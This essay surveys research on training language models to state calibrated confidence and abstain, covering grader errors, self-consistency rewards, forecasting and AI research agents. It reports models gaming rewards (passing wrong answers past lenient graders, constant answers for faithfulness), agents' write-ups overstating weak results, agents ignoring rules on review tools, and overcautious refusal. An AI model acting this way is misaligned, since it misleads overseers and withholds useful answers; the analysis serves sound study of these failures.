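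| Test set and model | Good decisions: answering everything | Good decisions: 50% threshold | Good decisions: declining everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeyondAIME: Qwen3-4B, before training | 29% | 34% | 71% |
| BeyondAIME: Qwen3-4B, calibration reward | 40% | 78% | 61% |
| BeyondAIME: GPT-5 | 68% | 72% | 32% |
| SimpleQA: Qwen3-4B, before training | 6% | 14% | 94% |
| SimpleQA: Qwen3-4B, calibration reward | 6% | 54% | 94% |
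| SimpleQA: Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 31% | 66% | 69% |
| SimpleQA: GPT-5 | 44% | 73% | 56% |

On BeyondAIME, the calibration reward made the threshold useful. The trained model made good decisions 78% of the time, more than if it had answered every problem or declined every problem. It also made more good decisions than GPT-5, although it could solve far fewer problems.

On SimpleQA, the threshold helped much less than refusing every question would have. The trained model made bad decisions on 46% of the questions, either by answering wrongly or by declining when it knew the answer. It knew the answer to at most 6% of the questions, so it must have given a wrong answer with 50% confidence or more on at least 40%. Before training, that figure was at least 80%. The reward therefore prevented many errors on a kind of task the model nearly always fails, but many remained.

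A higher threshold would remove more of them, since the trained model's confidence on SimpleQA carries some information. But the user would have to know that 50% confidence means something different for obscure facts than for mathematics. The problem isn't limited to small models, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 would also have made slightly more good decisions by declining every question.

### Tasks beyond the model and questions with no answer

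A model may be unable to answer because the task is too hard for it or because the question has no answer. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models to respond differently in the two cases. They built pairs of solvable and unsolvable puzzles, for instance by blocking a junction in a maze that every route to the exit passes through. For mathematics, they had a model insert contradictions into competition problems.

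A correct solution earns 1, and so does correctly declaring a problem unsolvable. Calling a solvable problem unsolvable costs 0.5, and a wrong solution earns 0. If the model says the task is beyond its capacity, it receives

$$\lambda(\tau - \beta)$$

where $\beta$ is the share of the group's attempts that were right, $\tau$ is a target accuracy that rises towards 1 during training, and $\lambda$ is a fixed weight. Admitting defeat thus earns most when every attempt fails, and it loses points when the model succeeds more often than the target.

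The training worked well for contradictions. Qwen3-4B recognized 87.5% of the unsolvable problems, up from 38.8%, and solved 69.4% of the solvable ones, up from 43.4%. Unsolvable examples were essential. When the researchers trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model without them, it recognized only 4.2% of unsolvable problems with the penalty for false alarms and 68.8% without it.

It worked less well at getting models to report that they couldn't solve a task. The 1.7-billion-parameter model solved no mazes before or after training, but after training it reported being unable to solve only 0.6% of the easy mazes and 6.8% of the hard ones. Half of the hard mazes were solvable, so even if all those reports on hard mazes were for solvable ones, the model gave a wrong route or a false "unsolvable" for at least 86% of the solvable ones. Its 79% success at identifying unsolvable hard mazes is weak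 evidence that it could recognize them, since it may have been calling most mazes unsolvable.

The reward may have encouraged that. The training set had 100 solvable mazes and 59 unsolvable ones, so a model that called every maze unsolvable would earn about 0.06 per maze, slightly more than the 0 it would get for a wrong route. The model also never declined a maze before training, so GRPO had few chances to reward it for declining. That can't be the whole explanation, because when Peng and colleagues trained the same model with TruthRL's reward, it declined 13% of the easy mazes and 24% of the hard ones.

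Peng and colleagues consider TruthRL too cautious. In their comparison, the small model declined 18.6% of all problems with TruthRL's reward and 10.6% with their own version, and its overall accuracy was 39.0% and 45.5%, respectively. Overall accuracy combines solving solvable problems and recognizing unsolvable ones. On the solvable problems, the two models did about equally well, at 22.9% and 22.2%, so the extra refusals prevented almost no correct solutions. The whole difference in accuracy came from the unsolvable problems, which TruthRL's model recognized less often.

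The ability to recognize contradictions carried over unevenly to new puzzles. On Zebra Logic, a set of deduction puzzles, Qwen3-4B detected 87% of unsolvable cases, up from 69%. On the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile game, it detected 16%, up from 0%, and the smaller model reached only 1%.

Ordinary reasoning training doesn't seem to teach models when to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues (2025), cited by Damani and colleagues, tested models on AbstentionBench, a benchmark of unanswerable questions. They found that models struggle to abstain when they should, and that training them to reason often makes this worse. In medicine, if the correct option is deleted from a multiple-choice question, the only safe response is to abstain. Models tend to remain confident on such questions, and some keep choosing a wrong option while others decline much more often.

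Developers of frontier models face the same choice between errors and refusals, and they don't always choose more caution. Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5, but its net score is slightly lower, so it probably got fewer than half of its additional answers right.

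## When the grader is wrong or missing

A calibration reward requires a grade for every answer, and Tan and colleagues assume that these grades are correct when they set conditions for a safe reward. If the grader makes mistakes, a model maximizes its reward by reporting the chance that the grader will approve its answer, which can be far from the chance that the answer is right. Tan and colleagues list this as a limitation but don't measure it.

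### What a faulty grader rewards

Suppose a grader passes a share $u$ of wrong answers and fails a share $v$ of right ones. If a model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, the grader approves it with probability

$$q = p(1-v) + (1-p)u = u + (1-u-v)\,p$$

A proper scoring rule pays most for the true probability of whatever it scores. Here it scores approval, so the best confidence is $q$.

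Suppose a model gives 100 answers, and the grader passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 5% of right ones. If 10 answers are right, the grader approves 9.5 right answers and 27 wrong ones on average, so the rewarded confidence is 36.5%, although the model is right 10% of the time. If 90 are right, it approves 85.5 right answers and 3 wrong ones, so the rewarded confidence is 88.5%. The table compares this lenient grader with a strict one, which passes no wrong answers but fails 20% of right ones.

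| Chance of being right | Rewarded confidence: lenient grader | Error | Rewarded confidence: strict grader | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36.5% | +26.5 points | 8% | −2 points |
| 30% | 49.5% | +19.5 points | 24% | −6 points |
| 50% | 62.5% | +12.5 points | 40% | −10 points |
| 70% | 75.5% | +5.5 points | 56% | −14 points |
| 90% | 88.5% | −1.5 points | 72% | −18 points |

The lenient grader recreates the hard-easy effect because it marks 30% of wrong answers correct. These errors have the most effect when the model gets most answers wrong. On tasks the model can't do at all, the rewarded confidence is 30%, and more training won't lower it.

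A developer who tests the model with the same grader won't notice the problem, because the model that states 36.5% has a calibration error of zero when measured against that grader's verdicts.

The strict grader resembles a faulty answer key, or a rule that requires an exact text match, like the one that marked "French" wrong for Jacques Sernas. This grader makes the model underconfident, mostly on tasks it does well. But a faulty key can also cause overconfidence if it contains a common misconception that the model shares. The grader then always marks the wrong answer correct, and the model gets the most reward by being fully confident in it.

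A developer who knows the two error rates can correct for them by replacing the Brier term's usual target, 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection, with $(z-u)/(1-u-v)$, where $z$ is the grader's verdict. For the lenient grader, an approval then counts as 1.08 and a rejection as −0.46. These targets average 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, so the best confidence is again $p$.

To find the error rates, the developer needs a sample of answers with trustworthy grades. The rates also have to stay the same as tasks get harder, which seems unlikely, because a grader that catches arithmetic slips may miss gaps in advanced proofs. If the grader passes 50% of wrong answers on the hardest tasks, a model that is right 10% of the time there gets the most reward by stating 54.5% confidence. A correction fitted on easier tasks would remove only part of that overconfidence.

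A lenient grader also affects the answers the model learns to give. Under RLCR, the best average reward becomes $q^2$. When the model has a 10% chance of being right, that reward is 0.13 with the lenient grader and 0.01 with a perfect one. If the model learned to write wrong answers that always pass, it would earn the full reward of 1 by stating 100% confidence in them. Correctness-only training rewards such answers too, but RLCR also rewards the model for being certain of them.

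### A model that checks the facts

Long answers can't be checked against a single correct answer, so researchers often use a language model as the judge. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained two models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence of a factual answer. The judge receives each sentence along with evidence, such as search results about the subject, and scores how factual the sentence is. The reward is a form of log loss that compares the stated confidence with the judge's score, which depends on whether the judge finds support for the sentence in the evidence it has.

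The table shows results for the smaller model, Llama 3 8B, which trained only on questions from the first set. The comparison method, LUQ, samples several answers and measures how much they agree. The last three columns give the rank correlation between confidence and factuality, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect ranking.

| Test set | Calibration error: before training | LUQ | LoVeC | Rank correlation: before training | LUQ | LoVeC |
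|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildHallucinations | 6.0% | 21.5% | 2.5% | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Biographies | 24.1% | 29.5% | 4.2% | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| PopQA | 23.7% | 23.2% | 6.2% | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The model lowered its confidence, and its ranking also improved from almost nothing to the level that LUQ reaches by sampling. It was about 20 times faster than LUQ because it states its confidence in a single pass.

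This reward could encourage a model to give up, but Zhang, Zhu and colleagues looked for signs of that and found none. The reward is mostly log loss, with only a small bonus for factual sentences, so a model could earn nearly as much by writing obvious falsehoods at zero confidence as by writing obvious truths at full confidence. Yet answers stayed about as long and as factual as before, and the researchers found no systematic repetition or copying when they manually checked 100 outputs per method. The model's earlier training had taught it to write sensible answers, and one pass through the data may not have been enough to undo that.

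OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the test answers. To check its verdicts, two people graded 312 sentences using the same instructions. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with each other, and GPT-4o's scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with their average. GPT-4o therefore largely agreed with people about which sentences were more factual, but it could still have been too lenient. A judge that added two points to every false sentence could rank the sentences much as people do, so these correlations don't give us the error rates in the formula above.

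GPT-4o was too expensive to use as the judge in the main reinforcement learning runs, so a frozen copy of the model being trained did the judging. This worked surprisingly well even though the copy had learned the same falsehoods, probably because it was given search results that the model lacked when it wrote the answer. If the model always names the wrong birthplace, the judge can catch the mistake when the search results give the right one. If they don't mention a birthplace, the judge may make the same mistake and approve the sentence. Search results probably contain the least information about obscure subjects, which are also the ones models have learned least about.

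### Agreement with its own answers

A developer without outside evidence can still measure how consistently a model answers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) reward a model for stating a confidence that matches this consistency. They call this match faithful calibration, as opposed to factual calibration, which compares confidence with the truth.

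One method measures consistency by sampling 20 more responses to a question and having another model check whether each one agrees with a given sentence. Agreement counts as 1, disagreement as 0 and an unclear case as 0.5, and the average is the model's "intrinsic confidence" in the sentence. If 15 responses agree and 5 disagree, the reward favours a stated confidence of 75%, whether or not the sentence is true.

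The "metacognitive feedback" adds a second layer, in which the model predicts how well the confidence it stated for its answer matches its consistency. If this prediction is accurate, training reinforces a response with above-average faithfulness up to twice as strongly.

The main measure of faithfulness runs from 0 to 1, and a model whose stated confidence is unrelated to its consistency scores about 0.5. Training on 2,000 PopQA questions raised the average score over ten datasets from 0.60 to 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.54 to 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. Without the second layer, the two models averaged 0.77 and 0.51. The gains carried over to hard questions, and Qwen3-8B rose from 0.57 to 0.86 on SimpleQA. GPT-5 averaged 0.61 across the ten datasets.

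None of these scores depends on whether the model's answers are correct. Liu and colleagues also report a Brier score comparing consistency with accuracy, which shows how well a perfectly faithful model's stated confidence would predict correctness. Llama scored 0.26 after training. It got 41% of its answers right, so a constant confidence of 41% would have scored 0.24. Its consistency was therefore a slightly worse guide to correctness than its average accuracy. Qwen's consistency was more useful, scoring 0.19, compared with 0.25 for a constant confidence.

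Consistency can help on hard tasks if the model's wrong answers vary. If a model gives a different name each time it is asked about an obscure prize, its agreement is low, and the reward correctly lowers its stated confidence. But if it gives the same wrong name all 20 times, its intrinsic confidence is 100%, and the reward raises its stated confidence to match. A calibration reward with a correct answer key would instead push stated confidence towards zero.

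A model rewarded only for faithfulness could also earn a perfect score by giving the same answer every time with full confidence. This is similar to always answering "Unknown" with no confidence, but more harmful. Liu and colleagues guard against problems like this by also rewarding correct answers and factual calibration. Those rewards require known answers, so their results don't show what would happen on tasks that nobody can grade.

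### Waiting for the event

Forecasts can be graded once the outcome is known. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events. The model read news headlines from before a chosen date and stated the probability of the event. Its reward was the negative Brier score, calculated from the actual outcome. Some versions also trained on 100,000 automatically generated questions. The researchers showed each question only once, in chronological order, because a model that sees a question again can memorize what happened.

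The test used 1,265 questions that came after all the real training questions had been settled. ReMax and modified GRPO are training algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
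| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training made the small model better calibrated than o1 and at least as accurate, though the market still clearly outperformed both. *Future-as-Label* (2026) reports a similar result on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus: a model trained on settled events had better Brier scores than much larger models without this training. *FutureWorld* (2026) applies the same reward to agents that search for their own evidence on questions that are still open, and their forecasts improved over consecutive days of training.

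Standard GRPO did badly, as Bereket and Leskovec's calculation predicts. It put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% for the modified version. One question asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event. The model's output described this as very unlikely and then gave a probability of exactly zero. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) treats such extreme forecasts as a sign that the model isn't really searching and reasoning, and suggests stopping training early.

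A reward based on real outcomes corrects consistent mistakes better than one based on a judge or the model's agreement with itself. If a model always expects laws to pass sooner than they do, the outcomes will lower its reward, however firmly it holds the belief. But the correction comes only after the events, and each outcome provides little information. Suppose a model states 60% for events that happen 70% of the time. Its Brier score is on average only 0.01 worse than if it had stated 70%, and it takes about 340 independent events for that difference to exceed twice its standard error. For questions about the next decade, the first outcomes may come too late to be useful, and there may never be 340 similar cases.

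Scoring forecasts by their outcomes can also reward bad reasoning. When an unlikely event happens, the forecast that gave it a high probability gets the largest reward. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a single outcome can lead models to produce reasoning that rationalizes it. Luck averages out over many questions, but there may be few questions in the areas where a model forecasts worst. Turtel and colleagues report calibration only for all questions combined, so the improvement may have come mainly from subjects the model already understood.

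### Research without a reliable grader

Research is harder to grade than any of these tasks, because someone has to decide whether the work supports its conclusions. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI that avoided part of this problem. Agents had to invent a training technique that improved a model as much as a technique human researchers had recently published, which the agents had never seen. Epoch AI could measure the improvement directly.

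GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. The models' write-ups overstated these results.

Coding agents are also overconfident on tasks that a program can grade, but the tests expose their failures. Here, a judge that had only the write-up would have seen an inflated account of a weak result. If a calibration reward relied on such a judge, many failed projects would probably pass, and training would reinforce the confident claims. Epoch AI's measurement would make a much better grader, but it required a known human result for comparison, which most open problems lack.

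Human experts can judge such work, but only a small amount of it. The essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes "shadow evaluations", in which agents work on the question of a real study without seeing its results. The agents did all the engineering on two such questions, but the researchers who ran the original studies rejected both results. The agents also ignored explicit rules about how often to ask AI review tools for feedback, so they are unreliable even at using the checks they are given.

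Two rejections are useful evidence about those two projects, but they provide little evidence about how confident an agent should be in the next one. Even an agent with a 75% chance of success would fail twice in a row about 6% of the time. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports four attempts to have agents produce a machine learning paper on their own, three of which failed during implementation or evaluation. Reinforcement learning typically uses many thousands of verdicts, so experts could check a sample of a model judge's grades but couldn't replace the judge.

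Current models don't seem ready to be that judge. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, using 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 with three newer models. Two scored near chance and one scored below it. Newer models therefore aren't reliably better judges of research, even though they are better at much else.

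The formula for a faulty grader gives only a rough idea of the consequences here, because the judge chooses between two proposals instead of passing or failing one. If a judge gave the wrong verdict 40% of the time on good and bad work alike, a model would earn the most reward by stating 42% confidence in work with a 10% chance of being sound and 58% in work with a 90% chance. Baig, Joren and Benton estimate that people would match the expert labels 77% of the time. A 23% error rate would change the two figures to 28% and 72%, so even human graders would leave a model overconfident about its worst research.
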